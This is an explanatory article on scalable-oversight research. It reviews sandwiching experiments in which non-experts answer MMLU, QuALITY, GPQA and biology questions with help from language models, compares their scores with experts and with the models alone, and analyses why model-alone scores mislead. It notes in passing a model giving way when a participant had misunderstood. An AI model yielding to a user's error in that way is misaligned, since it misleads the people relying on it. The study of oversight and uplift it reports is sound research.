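# How accurately non-experts answer expert-level questions with help from a stronger AI model

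## What these experiments measure

In experiments on AI-assisted question answering, people without specialist training answer hard questions, such as those from organic chemistry or medical licensing exams, with help from a large language model. The model can answer more of the questions correctly than the people can alone, but it still gets many wrong. The participants consult it and choose an answer, and researchers count how many answers are right.

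These experiments test whether people who know less than a model can still get correct answers from it. People face a similar problem with human experts. A business owner who hires a lawyer to draft a contract knows what the contract is for, but usually can't tell whether a given clause will hold up. A language model makes this harder in one respect, because it can write a wrong answer as fluently as a right one.

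These experiments matter particularly to AI developers, who train models partly on human judgments of which replies are good. Those judgments lose their value once the replies become too specialised for the judges. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "scalable oversight" for the problem of reliably supervising a model that may outperform its supervisors on most of the skills a task requires.

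### Sandwiching

Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, proposed a way to study this problem in 2021, before any model was better than people at most things. Her main example was medical advice. GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, had learned from far more medical writing than any doctor could read, so it could plausibly give sick people better advice than strangers on Reddit. But it had also learned from outdated research and from amateurs' posts about their symptoms. It was trained to continue text plausibly, so it had no particular tendency to give the best advice it could.

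Cotra suggested choosing a task on which the model falls between two groups of people, one less capable than the model and one more capable. Researchers would then look for a way for the less capable group to get the model to perform as well as the more capable group would. This is called sandwiching. In the medical case, the less capable group might be people with no clinical training and the more capable group doctors. The untrained group would have to get sound advice from the model without asking a doctor or opening a medical textbook. Bowman and colleagues suggest that they might ask the model about the same problem in many different ways and accept only advice that it gives consistently and supports with reasonable-sounding evidence.

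Experts take no part until the end, when they mark the result. If a doctor could step in halfway, the experiment would show only that doctors can correct a model. Without expert help, the non-experts are in the position everyone would be in with a model that outperformed all human specialists, except that in the experiment an expert can find their mistakes afterwards.

The non-experts in these experiments understand the questions and try to answer them well, but they lack some knowledge or skill they need to do so reliably. The model has most of that knowledge but doesn't apply it reliably. The experts have it and apply it, so their score serves as the reference.

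Cotra meant for the non-experts to train the model or otherwise change how it behaves. Most later experiments are simpler. When Bowman and colleagues first tested sandwiching in 2022, they let participants talk to the model but not change it, and used an answer key instead of experts. Both changes make a study much cheaper, but answer keys exist only for questions with settled answers. Many of the judgments people would want a model's help with, such as whether a treatment plan is wise, have no answer key.

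### Comparing the scores

An experiment can produce four scores on the same kind of question. For example, non-experts might get 40% right unaided, the model 70% on its own, non-experts who can consult the model 62%, and specialists 85%. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is common.

Participants who had the model's help scored 22 points higher than unaided people. They still did worse than the model alone, since a participant who copied its answer every time, without reading the question, would have scored 70%. They also scored 23 points below the experts, so the help closed about half of the 45-point gap between unaided people and experts. Reporting only the 22-point gain would be accurate but would leave out most of what a reader would want to know.

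Assisted participants beat the model only if they correct more of its wrong answers than they reject of its right ones. Suppose the model gets 70 of 100 questions right, and participants reject 13 of its right answers and correct 5 of its wrong ones. They score 70 − 13 + 5 = 62. Rejecting the model when it is right is under-reliance, and accepting it when it is wrong is over-reliance. A more accurate model leaves fewer wrong answers to correct and more right answers to reject. Researchers call it complementarity when people and model together score higher than either does alone.

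The comparison that matters depends on the decision. Someone deciding whether to consult a model needs to know how people with a model compare with unaided people. An organisation that has a person review a model's answers before they reach users needs the comparison with the model alone, which shows whether the reviewer raises or lowers accuracy. It may have other reasons to keep a reviewer, such as accountability. Anyone hoping to do without specialists needs the comparison with experts.

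The four scores can also depend on whether answers are scored individually or combined by vote. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared lay participants recruited through Prolific with GPT-5-mini, a smaller version of OpenAI's GPT-5, on 952 questions from eight sources. Individual participants got 43.5% right on average. A majority vote over several people's answers to each question got 49.9%, without any participant knowing more. The model scored 68.9%, also by a vote, over 20 of its replies to each question. Its lead is therefore about 25 points over the average participant and 19 over the participants' vote. Comparing a vote by assisted people with the average unaided individual would credit the model with a gain that came partly from voting.

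### The question sets

Most studies borrow their questions from benchmarks, collections that researchers built to test models. Four of them recur.

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduces MMLU, a set of 15,908 four-option exam questions on 57 subjects. Students gathered the questions from freely available material, including practice questions for the American medical licensing exam. They range in difficulty from elementary mathematics to professional law. One medical question describes a man whose blood calcium is low after a thyroid operation and asks which damaged blood vessel explains it. Non-specialist workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, scored 34.5% on MMLU.

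The 89.8% usually cited as expert accuracy on MMLU is a rough estimate. Hendrycks and colleagues used the score of test-takers at the 95th percentile where they could find one (about 87% for the medical exam), made an educated guess where they could not, and averaged the results. The figure therefore estimates the accuracy of a hypothetical group with a top test-taker for every subject.

*QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) tests reading comprehension. Writers were paid to read stories and articles of roughly 1,500 to 6,000 words, many of them mid-century science fiction, and to write four-option questions that a skimming reader would get wrong. To check the questions, five people tried each one, with 40 seconds to look at the text and 5 more seconds to choose an answer. The hard half of the set consists of the questions that most of the five got wrong. The questions are fairly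 easy for readers with no time limit. On a sample of 367 questions, the majority vote of three new readers was right 93.5% of the time.

An expert on QuALITY is anyone who has read the story, so researchers can make the same person a non-expert by restricting access to the text. Bowman and colleagues gave participants five minutes with a text of about 5,000 words that normally takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. In several debate experiments, the debaters can read the text but the judge cannot. This gives researchers unusually good control over who knows what, but not having read a story is easier to make up for than not having a chemistry degree. A judge who sees the right paragraph of a short story can usually understand it immediately, while a correct line from a quantum mechanics textbook may not help someone who has never studied the subject.

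GPQA is a set of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and later studies quote its human baselines most often. David Rein and colleagues, who built the set, found that specialists answered 65% of the questions correctly, or 74% after discounting mistakes they recognised in hindsight. Skilled non-experts got 34%, although they could use the web freely and spent an average of more than 30 minutes on each question. So web access and half an hour do not make up for the missing training, at least on questions written to resist searching. Non-experts would have to improve by 31 points to match the first expert figure and by 40 to match the second.

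Many recent studies use only GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), a collection of benchmarks for testing AI agents, applies the full set's 65% and 34% baselines to Diamond, but they may not hold exactly for a selected subset. As a rough check, lay participants in Xu and colleagues' study scored 38.3% individually and 44.3% by majority vote on 88 Diamond questions.

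GPT-5-mini scored 68.2% on those 88 questions. With so few questions, the margin of error is about ten points either way, so this score is indistinguishable from the specialists' 65% and their corrected 74%. Sandwiching requires experts who outperform the model, and these results don't show that they do. A non-expert who reaches expert level on GPQA with a model like this one may simply have copied its answers. The questions are also public, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-5-mini may have been trained on some of them.

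*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is the hardest of the four. It contains 2,500 questions from subject specialists around the world, in dozens of fields with an emphasis on mathematics. Phan and colleagues tried each question on the leading models of the time and rejected it if the models answered correctly. Reviewers with graduate training then checked the remaining questions. Models scored low when the set was released partly because of this filtering.

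That selection makes the set awkward for assistance experiments. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini correctly answered 19.3% of their 88 questions from it, compared with 9.5% for individual lay participants. The model is more accurate than the participants, as sandwiching requires, but it is wrong four times out of five, so its answers give them little help. *ReThinker* (2026) puts the experts' average above 90%, which makes sense only if each specialist answers questions from their own field.

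### Chance level

Chance level, the accuracy expected from blind guessing, depends on the number of answer options. It is 25% for the four-option questions in MMLU, QuALITY and GPQA. In a debate, the judge usually chooses between two answers, so chance level is 50%.

Multi-select questions, which ask for every correct option, are much harder to guess. Five options allow 31 non-empty combinations, so a blind guess succeeds about 3% of the time if the scoring gives no partial credit. Questions that ask for a short written answer are almost impossible to guess. According to *ReThinker*, about 76% of the text-only questions in Humanity's Last Exam ask for a short written answer and 24% are multiple-choice. If the multiple-choice questions had five options each, guessing would score about 5% overall, roughly half of the 9.5% that Xu's participants scored.

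A simple model allows a rough correction. Suppose that people know the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guess blindly on the rest, with chance level *c*. Their score is then *s* = *k* + (1 − *k*)*c*, which gives

*k* = (*s* − *c*) / (1 − *c*).

A score of 60% means *k* = 20% on two-option questions and about 47% on four-option questions. On GPQA, skilled non-experts with web access and half an hour per question scored 34%, which gives *k* = 12%, so they knew the answer to roughly one question in eight. The specialists scored 65%, which gives *k* = 53%.

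The correction is crude because people seldom guess blindly. They rule out one or two options first, so *k* overestimates what they know, and a well-made wrong option can push their scores below chance. Within a single format, the correction never changes the ranking of scores, so it matters mainly when one study used two options and another used four. After the correction, a debate judge who goes from 50% to 60% on two-option questions has gained as much as a participant who goes from 25% to 40% on a four-option exam.

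## Open conversation with a model on exam questions

The simplest way to help a non-expert is to let them ask the model whatever they like. Bowman and colleagues did this in 2022, in the first test of Cotra's proposal, and their participants were more accurate than the model they consulted. A much larger study with a stronger model did not replicate that result.

### The 2022 experiment

The model was a 52-billion-parameter chat assistant that Anthropic, the AI developer running the experiment, had trained on human ratings to be helpful. It was weak by current standards. Surge AI, a company that supplies people to label data, recruited ten participants. Five worked on MMLU exam questions and five on QuALITY stories with a five-minute limit. Each person answered 100 questions with the assistant, then 100 different ones without it or web search. Surge paid them at least $20 an hour, with no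 bonus for right answers, but they took the work seriously and each sent back several pages of notes.

On MMLU the chat window started empty, so the model had no information about the question until the participant typed something. On QuALITY the conversation began with the story, and when the five minutes ran out the interface submitted whichever answer the participant had selected. A reset button cleared the model's memory of the conversation but left the old messages on the participant's screen. The instructions explained that this was useful because the assistant was very reluctant to contradict itself, so one early mistake could distort everything it wrote afterwards.

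Participants chose an answer and one of five confidence levels, from 25% (a pure guess) to 100%. The interface then showed them the correct answer.

Bowman and colleagues tested the model alone in three ways. First, they gave it the question and took the answer letter it rated most likely. Second, on MMLU only, they put five solved questions before the new one. Third, they had the model write out its reasoning 20 times. Another model, trained to predict which replies people prefer, picked the best, and the first model based its answer on that one.

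| | MMLU | Timed QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided, average individual | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Unaided, majority vote weighted by confidence | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Model alone, direct answer | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, after five solved examples | 61.9% | not tested |
| Model alone, best of 20 attempts at reasoning | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Assisted, average individual | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Assisted, majority vote weighted by confidence | 78.0% | 86.0% |

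Assisted individuals beat the model's best score by about 10 points on both tasks. They beat unaided individuals by 18 points on MMLU and 28 on QuALITY. Even the majority votes of assisted participants were below the expert figures of 90% on MMLU and 93.5% on QuALITY.

The MMLU participants were not typical crowd workers. They scored 57% unaided, whereas the Mechanical Turk workers tested by Hendrycks and colleagues scored 34.5%. The model's best score was higher than a typical participant's, but about the same as the 66.0% that four unaided participants reached by majority vote.

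### How participants got more out of the model

Conversations on MMLU averaged 10.9 turns and two resets. Participants learned to trust the model on single facts but not on long chains of reasoning, and especially not on arithmetic. They therefore broke questions up, and many asked for definitions and individual facts before asking for help with the whole question. One participant wrote that this order kept them from "getting primed" by a wrong answer before they understood the material.

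Participants also tested the options one at a time. They would turn an option into a statement, ask whether it was true or false, reset the chat, and do the same with the next option. If the model answered "true" for two incompatible options, this revealed uncertainty that a single confident reply would have hidden. One person noticed that a true-or-false question also left the model less room to make up a plausible justification for its answer.

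In one transcript, the participant works on a property law question. A widower sells farmland to a developer, and the deed limits any later subdivision to single-family houses on lots of at least two acres. The question asks whether this limit is an easement, an affirmative covenant, a covenant for quiet enjoyment or a negative covenant. The participant first described the case without the options, and the model called the limit a restrictive covenant, which was not one of them. The participant then reset the chat and asked what the listed terms meant and which of them fitted a limit on lot size. The model chose negative covenant. After another reset, the participant entered the whole question with its options, got the same answer and correctly selected it. A negative covenant is a promise not to do something, so someone who knows no property law can see that the deed contains one.

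Participants could also get the model to revise its answer by pointing out an error in its reasoning. But it was just as ready to give way when a participant had misunderstood.

On QuALITY, the most reliable method was to ask the model for a quotation containing the answer, then search the story to check that the passage existed. Even a paraphrase often included a distinctive term, such as "radium gun", that led to the right page. Participants found the model much less dependable on questions of interpretation, such as the message of a story, where it tended to make things up or rely on weak evidence. With five minutes per question, they seldom had time to reset, averaging 0.1 resets per conversation.

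### Confident mistakes

With the assistant, average confidence rose from 54% to 80% on MMLU and from 38% to 75% on QuALITY. Much of that rise was justified, since accuracy also rose, but the weighted majority vote was overconfident when its confidence was highest. It reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 of the 100 MMLU questions but was right on only 81% of those, so about 16 of its 22 errors came with maximum confidence. On QuALITY it reached maximum confidence on 89 questions and was right on 88% of them, so about 11 of its 14 errors were among them.

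Part of this comes from how the vote combines the participants' probabilities. Bowman and colleagues multiplied together the probabilities that the four participants gave to each option. If the products are then scaled to add up to one, four people who are each only 60% sure of the same option give it a combined probability of more than 99%. That would be reasonable if the four had separate sources of information, but they had all consulted the same model, and when it misled one of them it could easily mislead the others.

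The careful questioning described above could also fail. One MMLU question asks which leadership style got the most work out of the people in a 1939 experiment by the psychologist Kurt Lewin and two colleagues. A participant tested the options as true-or-false statements in separate new conversations. The model rejected laissez-faire and authoritarian leadership, and both times it credited leaders who involved the group in decisions. The participant chose democratic leadership, but the answer key gives authoritarian leadership.

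Resetting the conversation exposes errors that vary between attempts, but not a false belief that the model repeats every time. The one warning sign in this case was that the model named laissez-faire leadership as the least productive in one reply and authoritarian leadership in the other. A participant would have caught this only by comparing the details of the two replies, not just their verdicts.

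### Testing the claim of beating the model

Bowman and colleagues published results for only four of the five people in each group. Without help, the fifth person in each had done far better than the rest, scoring 84% on MMLU against an average of 57% for the others, and 89% on QuALITY against 49%. Both had also outscored the model. Bowman and colleagues couldn't rule out cheating entirely, but they thought it more likely that one was exceptionally good at trivia and the other at speed-reading.

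Sandwiching excludes participants like these, but leaving them out makes the gain from assistance look larger. Including the fifth person would raise the unaided MMLU average to about 63%. If the assistant had made no difference to that person's score, the assisted average would rise to about 77%, and the gain would shrink from 18 points to under 15. The lead over the model would grow, but partly because of someone who didn't need the assistant.

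Another problem is that participants saw the correct answer after each of their hundred questions, so they could learn which ways of questioning the model worked. Someone supervising a model on a question that nobody can answer gets no such feedback. Bowman and colleagues looked for a learning effect and found little. In the assisted condition, two of the four MMLU participants and three of the four QuALITY participants did better in the second half than in the first, and the average improvement was 0.7%. Comparing halves would miss anything that people learned in the first ten questions, though. The instructions had also already told them a good deal, including when to reset and that the assistant alone would get fewer than three-quarters of the questions right.

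*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a re-analysis of earlier experiments on human–AI teams, suggests that feedback matters. It argues that people have to learn when to rely on their own judgment and when to rely on the AI's, particularly if each is good at different kinds of cases.

The order of the conditions worked against Bowman and colleagues' result. Because everyone did the assisted questions first, any practice helped the unaided score.

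Each condition used different questions, so the assisted questions may have been a little easier or harder than the unaided ones, or than the full validation sets on which Bowman and colleagues scored the model. With 100 questions, a score of 75% has a standard error of up to 4.3 points from the choice of questions alone. The assisted participants' 9.8-point lead over the model on MMLU is therefore compatible with a true lead of about 1 to 18 points. That lead also comes from only four people, although none of them scored below 71% with the assistant on either task.

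The most serious doubt concerns the model-alone score. Changing the prompt raised it from 57.2% to 65.6% on MMLU and from 59.2% to 66.9% on QuALITY, and these gains were nearly as large as the lead that people using the model still had over it. Several of the participants' methods need little human judgment. A program could put each option to the model as a true-or-false question in a fresh conversation, or demand a quotation and check that it appears in the story. Bowman and colleagues suggested that their participants' simple prompting strategies might point towards automatic ones. The experiment shows that patient questioning got more accurate answers from this model than a few standard prompts did, but not how much of the lead depended on a person doing the questioning. Many current models reason at length before answering without being asked, which leaves less room for the kind of improvement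 that the 2022 participants achieved.

### A larger test with stronger models

In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) ran a similar comparison on a much larger scale. For their main study, they recruited 650 people in the United States through Prolific and randomly assigned each to OpenAI's GPT-4o or Meta's much smaller Llama-3.1-8b. Including two earlier pilots, they collected 7,336 conversations about 396 MMLU questions, but their analysis uses only the main study.

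The questions come from five MMLU subjects: elementary, high school and college mathematics, conceptual physics, and moral scenarios. Chang and colleagues chose mathematics partly because it was still difficult for models. They removed faulty questions by using published annotations of MMLU errors and checking every question that o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, got wrong. Many of the remaining questions are not expert-level. Participants got about 80% of elementary mathematics right by themselves, and moral scenarios require no special training. College mathematics, with 38 questions, comes closest to testing non-experts on a specialist's questions. Chang and colleagues limited the number of these questions because pilot participants found them too hard and tended to accept the model's first answer.

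Each participant answered three questions and an attention check alone, then nine questions with the chatbot. Half, the "answer-first" group, had to try each of the nine alone before opening the chat. The "direct-to-AI" group could use the chatbot at once. Chang and colleagues included the answer-first group because it showed the same person's answer to the same question with and without help. They included the other group because people outside experiments usually don't write down an answer before they consult a chatbot. Everyone had to send the chatbot at least one message per question. Participants earned $5, plus 10 cents for each right answer.

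Chang and colleagues also measured each model's accuracy on its own, using two methods. The first, common on leaderboards, made the model reply with a single letter, which gave it no room to work anything out. In the second, "free-text" method, they pasted in the question with its options, let the model reply as it liked, and had GPT-4o extract the answer from the reply. They collected 50 answers per question from each model with each method.

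| Subject | Model | Unaided | Model alone, one letter | Model alone, free text | Assisted, direct-to-AI | Assisted, answer-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | GPT-4o | 78% | 74% | 99% | 92% | 90% |
| High school mathematics | GPT-4o | 41% | 49% | 85% | 70% | 73% |
| College mathematics | GPT-4o | 28% | 44% | 73% | 52% | 52% |
| Conceptual physics | GPT-4o | 55% | 96% | 97% | 84% | 84% |
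| Moral scenarios | GPT-4o | 73% | 80% | 72% | 79% | 78% |
| Elementary mathematics | Llama-3.1-8b | 81% | 43% | 88% | 86% | 90% |
| High school mathematics | Llama-3.1-8b | 45% | 30% | 64% | 62% | 64% |
| College mathematics | Llama-3.1-8b | 40% | 30% | 41% | 46% | 48% |
| Conceptual physics | Llama-3.1-8b | 46% | 57% | 62% | 67% | 73% |
| Moral scenarios | Llama-3.1-8b | 79% | 31% | 49% | 72% | 74% |

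(The one-letter scores are those that the models got after seeing five solved examples.)

GPT-4o helped people a great deal in mathematics and physics, but in physics and at all three levels of mathematics they still did significantly worse than GPT-4o alone, by 7 to 21 points. In conceptual physics, it raised accuracy from 55% to 84%, but a participant who gave GPT-4o the question and copied its answer would have scored 97%. The widest gap was in college mathematics, where people scored 28% unaided and 52% with GPT-4o, while GPT-4o alone scored 73%.

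The results with Llama are closer to those from 2022. Assisted participants matched the model in mathematics, and in physics the answer-first group beat it by 11 points, although that difference fell just short of statistical significance. Moral scenarios differed because participants scored higher by themselves (79%) than the model did (49%). With Llama's help, they scored 5 to 7 points lower than they did alone, a drop that could be due to chance.

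Small differences in this table don't mean much, because chance alone can produce large ones. Before using a chatbot, participants in the GPT-4o group got 28% of college mathematics questions right and those in the Llama group got 40%, and the groups differed only by chance at that point.

Trying the question first made little difference. With Llama, the group that answered first scored 2 to 6 points higher in all five subjects. With GPT-4o, there was no consistent pattern. Bowman and colleagues cite earlier research in which teams did worse when people saw the AI's answer before attempting the problem. Their own participants had come to the same view, but any such effect here is small.

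In the answer-first group, participants corrected 54% of their wrong answers after consulting the chatbot and abandoned 10% of their right ones. At those rates, a person who gets 55 of 100 questions right alone would gain about 24 and lose 5 or 6, for a score of about 74.

### Why the model's own score was a poor guide

In ChatBench, a model's score on its own, the kind a leaderboard reports, was a poor predictor of how well people did with its help. The one-letter scores differed by an average of 21 points from the scores of people using the same model on the same subject, and the free-text scores differed by 10. The gap between the two models also narrowed when people used them. GPT-4o led Llama by 25 points in free text, but people using GPT-4o led people using Llama by only 9 points in the direct-to-AI group and 5 in the answer-first group.

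People's accuracy on single questions was no easier to predict. The correlation between a model's free-text accuracy on a question and people's accuracy on it when using that model was about 0.45. The small number of people who answered each question seems to explain little of that weakness. When Chang and colleagues simulated the same number of people per question, assuming they did exactly as well with the model as it did alone, the correlation was between 0.88 and 0.94. Predicting how much people would improve was even harder, with correlations of 0.26 and 0.27.

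Most of the explanation lies in what participants typed. The free-text method gives the model the complete question and all four options, but participants often asked something else. Chang and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify the conversations, and it classified only 34% as following the pattern a benchmark assumes, in which the user restates the question almost exactly, the model answers and the user submits that answer.

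Chang and colleagues then looked at questions that a model got right on all 50 attempts but a participant using it got wrong. There were more than 300 such conversations with GPT-4o. It gave the participant the right answer in only 36% of them, a wrong answer in 21% and no clear answer in 43%. In 69% of these conversations, the participant's first message did not closely restate the question. Participants typically asked a related question and left out something that mattered, such as a number needed to solve a mathematics problem. The 116 such conversations with Llama were similar, except that Llama gave a wrong answer more often (43%) and an unclear one less often (34%).

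So in most of these errors, the right answer never appeared on the person's screen.

The experiment made this more likely because Chang and colleagues disabled copying and pasting of the question. They wanted to keep participants from using outside tools, and people with a question of their own usually have it in their heads, not in a document. That makes sense if the aim is to imitate everyday use, but it probably exaggerates the loss for a student with a printed exam question or a company employee checking a file, who can give the model the full text. Chang and colleagues say that their free-text score is a good estimate of what copying and pasting would achieve.

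Conversation also produced right answers that the model didn't reach alone. Chang and colleagues examined questions that a model got right less than 10% of the time but that a participant using it answered correctly. In nearly half of these conversations (49% for GPT-4o, 43% for Llama), the model gave the participant the right answer, so the participant's wording had drawn out an answer that the question alone rarely did. In about a tenth, the model moved from a wrong or unclear answer to the right one during the conversation. In the rest, the participant chose correctly against the model's advice or without it, which happened more often with Llama. This fits what Bowman and colleagues saw, but in ChatBench such gains were usually too few to offset the losses with GPT-4o. Assisted accuracy was higher than GPT-4o's own on 15% of questions and lower on 57%. For Llama, the figures were 44% and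 39%.

Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, reanalyzed the answer-first data using only the 2,199 cases in which the model had recommended a definite answer. In these cases, people got 61.2% right alone and 82.4% with help. People using GPT-4o got 85.1% right, while GPT-4o alone got 88.4%. That 3-point gap is much smaller than the gap of about 10 points in the full data. The two gaps aren't strictly comparable, because the first weights every case equally and the second weights the five subjects equally. Still, the difference is what one would expect if many of the losses came from conversations in which the model never settled on an answer.

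The remaining shortfall partly reflects too little trust in the model. When participants' first answers differed from GPT-4o's, they switched to its answer about 70% of the time. Kong and colleagues simulated a rule that picked whichever answer was more likely to be right, given the participant's stated confidence and the model's success rate on that question. The rule chose GPT-4o's answer in 92% of disagreements and raised accuracy from 85.1% to 87.7%, which was still no better than copying the model every time. They estimated that participants gave the model's evidence about a quarter of the weight it deserved.

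That estimate is too harsh, because Kong and colleagues took the model's success rate on a question from up to 50 repeated attempts, and no participant could see that number. Some of what looks like distrust is participants not knowing which questions the model is good at. With Llama, the same rule did 1.4 points worse than the participants. Kong and colleagues suggest that participants did better there because they could read and judge the model's reasoning, which the rule didn't take into account.

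### Other tasks and newer models

Two other experiments found large gains from models in the same range of ability. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann had 667 people solve reasoning problems with and without AI. GPT-4o raised their accuracy by 29 points and Llama-3.1-8B by 23, so a much better model again brought only a somewhat larger gain. The weakest participants improved most, although the strongest still scored highest. People who were good at working out what others do and don't know did better with the AI, but no better alone. That would help explain ChatBench's failed conversations, where people left out information the model needed. Both gains are measured against unaided people, so we can't tell from them whether anyone beat the model.

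In *Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants* (2026), people using an assistant significantly outscored the same assistant answering the questions directly, with every model tested. The assistant retrieved passages from a source document before it replied, a technique known as retrieval-augmented generation. Participants split questions into smaller ones, and on multiple-choice questions some worked backwards from the options, much as Bowman's participants had. The task also resembled timed QuALITY in that participants had the document and could check the assistant against it. A quarter of the time they preferred to use the document and the assistant together. Participants in ChatBench could check the chatbot only against their own knowledge of mathematics or physics.

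These experiments used models that are now well behind the frontier, and MMLU is poorly suited to repeating them with better ones. GPT-4o already got 99% of ChatBench's elementary mathematics questions and 97% of its physics questions right, which leaves people almost nothing to correct. Researchers working with newer models have turned to other tasks. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026) describes an experiment in which teams estimated the probability of 30 events on Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. The models ranged from two small ones to Gemini 3 Pro, released by Google in late 2025. People's abilities predicted how good the joint forecasts were, but the models' benchmark scores did not. ChatBench found the same mismatch between benchmark scores and joint performance, but in the forecasting experiment nobody could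 have copied the answers, because the events hadn't been decided yet.

The forecasters used the model in three ways. Some adopted its forecast with little thought, some used it to check their own guess, and some went back and forth with it. They weren't assigned to these styles, and style was correlated with ability, so the experiment can't show whether less skilled forecasters would benefit from copying how more skilled ones work.

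In a case study in *OmniScientist* (2025), each participant answered five Humanity's Last Exam questions unaided and five with help from GPT-5. GPT-5 alone got none right, so beating it meant little. ChatBench's physics questions had the opposite problem, because the model was so accurate that copying its answers was the best strategy.

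## Biology questions and medical scenarios with recent models

Two studies from February 2026 tested people on tasks that were harder or more realistic than school and university exam questions. In one, people without biology training were several times more accurate on specialist questions when they used the leading models of mid-2025. In the other, members of the public who used chatbots from 2024 to judge medical symptoms did no better than people who searched the web or relied on what they already knew. In both studies, the models usually scored higher alone than people did with their help, as GPT-4o had on ChatBench's mathematics and physics questions.

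### Specialist biology questions

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues measured the "uplift" that models give non-experts, meaning their gain over people who have only the internet. The tasks were "in silico", meaning done on a computer rather than in a laboratory, and covered "dual-use" biology, which can serve both medicine and weapons. The team works at Scale AI, which supplies data for training models, and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation.

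The researchers recruited 57 people and classed them as biology novices based on their self-reported backgrounds. Ten had mostly studied subjects such as English, film, psychology and sociology. Over two months, these ten answered written and multiple-choice questions, using models on one task and only the web on the next. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program in Python. Most did a single long coding or design task, and the researchers randomly assigned each person to work with or without models.

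The ten participants alternated between conditions, so differences in ability between them could not distort the comparison. But the same ten people gave all the answers on six of the eight question sets, so the results depend heavily on who they were. Some participants in the study had experience evaluating models or writing prompts, which most of the public doesn't have. One mentioned past laboratory work in a note on a task, so the label "novice" was slightly loose.

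| Question set | Format | Time limit per task | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Mark every correct statement | 1.5 hours | 60 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Mark every correct statement | 1.5 hours | 40 |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Mark every correct statement | 1.5 hours | 40 |
| LAB-Bench | Choose one option | 1.5 hours | 28 |
| World Class Biology | Short written answer | 6 hours | 20 |
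| Humanity's Last Exam | Choose one option | 4 hours | 18 |
| Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark | Coding | 5 hours | 3 |
| Long-Form Virology | Long task in several parts | 13 hours | 1 |

These limits were far more generous than those in ChatBench or Bowman's five-minute reading tasks. Every half hour, participants wrote down their best guess and their confidence in it. They stopped when time ran out or they had made no real progress since the last check. The researchers paid the ten $28 an hour and the programmers $50, with no bonus for right answers.

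Unaided participants could search the web, but with AI summaries turned off. Assisted participants could use Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and several other models, and could switch between them. They also had Gemini Deep Research, which searches the web and writes a long report, and they used it on 37.5% of tasks. The researchers added Claude Opus 4 after Anthropic released it halfway through the study, but only 11% of participants used it, and it had no significant effect on the results.

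### What "4.16 times more accurate" means

Non-experts with models had 4.16 times the odds of answering correctly as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. The headline result is worded as "4.16 times more accurate", but the figure is not a ratio of two accuracies.

Zhang and colleagues estimate that assistance raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, after adjusting for differences between people and questions. The odds ratio of 4.16 gives a similar result. An unaided accuracy of 5% is odds of 0.05 / 0.95 = 0.053, and multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, or an accuracy of 0.219 / 1.219, about 18%. The ends of the confidence interval correspond to accuracies of about 12% and 27%.

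Accuracy rose by 12 or 13 points, to about three and a half times its starting level, but assisted people still got more than 80% of answers wrong. The odds ratio is fairly close to the ratio of accuracies here because right answers were rare. If people had started at 50%, the same odds ratio would have raised them to 81%, only 1.6 times their starting accuracy.

Scores were this low partly because the three "capabilities tests" are multi-select, with 4 to 10 statements per question and no partial credit. A blind guess is right once in 15 tries with four statements and once in 1,023 with ten. Unaided people scored 5.1% on the Virology Capabilities Test, about what blind guessing could produce on its shorter questions, so an hour and a half with a search engine helped them very little. The researchers also counted how many statements each person would have had to select or deselect to reach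 the right answer. By this more lenient measure, too, people with models were closer at every half-hour check.

### Comparison with unaided people and experts

Assisted people outscored unaided people on seven of the eight sets. The table below gives the scores that Zhang and colleagues discuss individually. A dash marks a comparison for which they give no figure in that discussion.

| Question set | Unaided (web only) | Assisted | Experts (web only) | Models alone |
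|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% | – |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% | 41.1% (average model) |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | – | 25.3% | 32.5% | 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench | – | 42.2% | – | 60.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | – | 27.8% | – | 10.7% (average), 21.1% (best) |
| Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark, coding task with the largest gain | 16.7% | 77.8% | – | – |
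| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | – | – |

On the two tests with scores for both groups, assisted people scored 23 and 31 points higher than unaided people, far more than chance would produce with 40 to 60 questions. The 61-point gain on the coding task is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because only about 15 people did each coding task. Seven successes among nine assisted people and one among six unaided people would give exactly the scores in the table. Nobody succeeded at another of the three coding tasks, with or without a model.

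The researchers had expert scores for four question sets, and assisted non-experts scored higher than the experts on three of them. These included the virology and pathogen tests, where unaided non-experts scored below the experts. This is a much stronger result than on MMLU and QuALITY, where assisted people scored well below experts.

The experts scored only 22% to 33% on the three tests in the table. They had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while non-experts had up to 90 minutes. The experts could use any resource except models and colleagues, so the comparison doesn't show how much expert training would add if everyone had the same models. An expert with Gemini 2.5 Pro might have beaten both groups.

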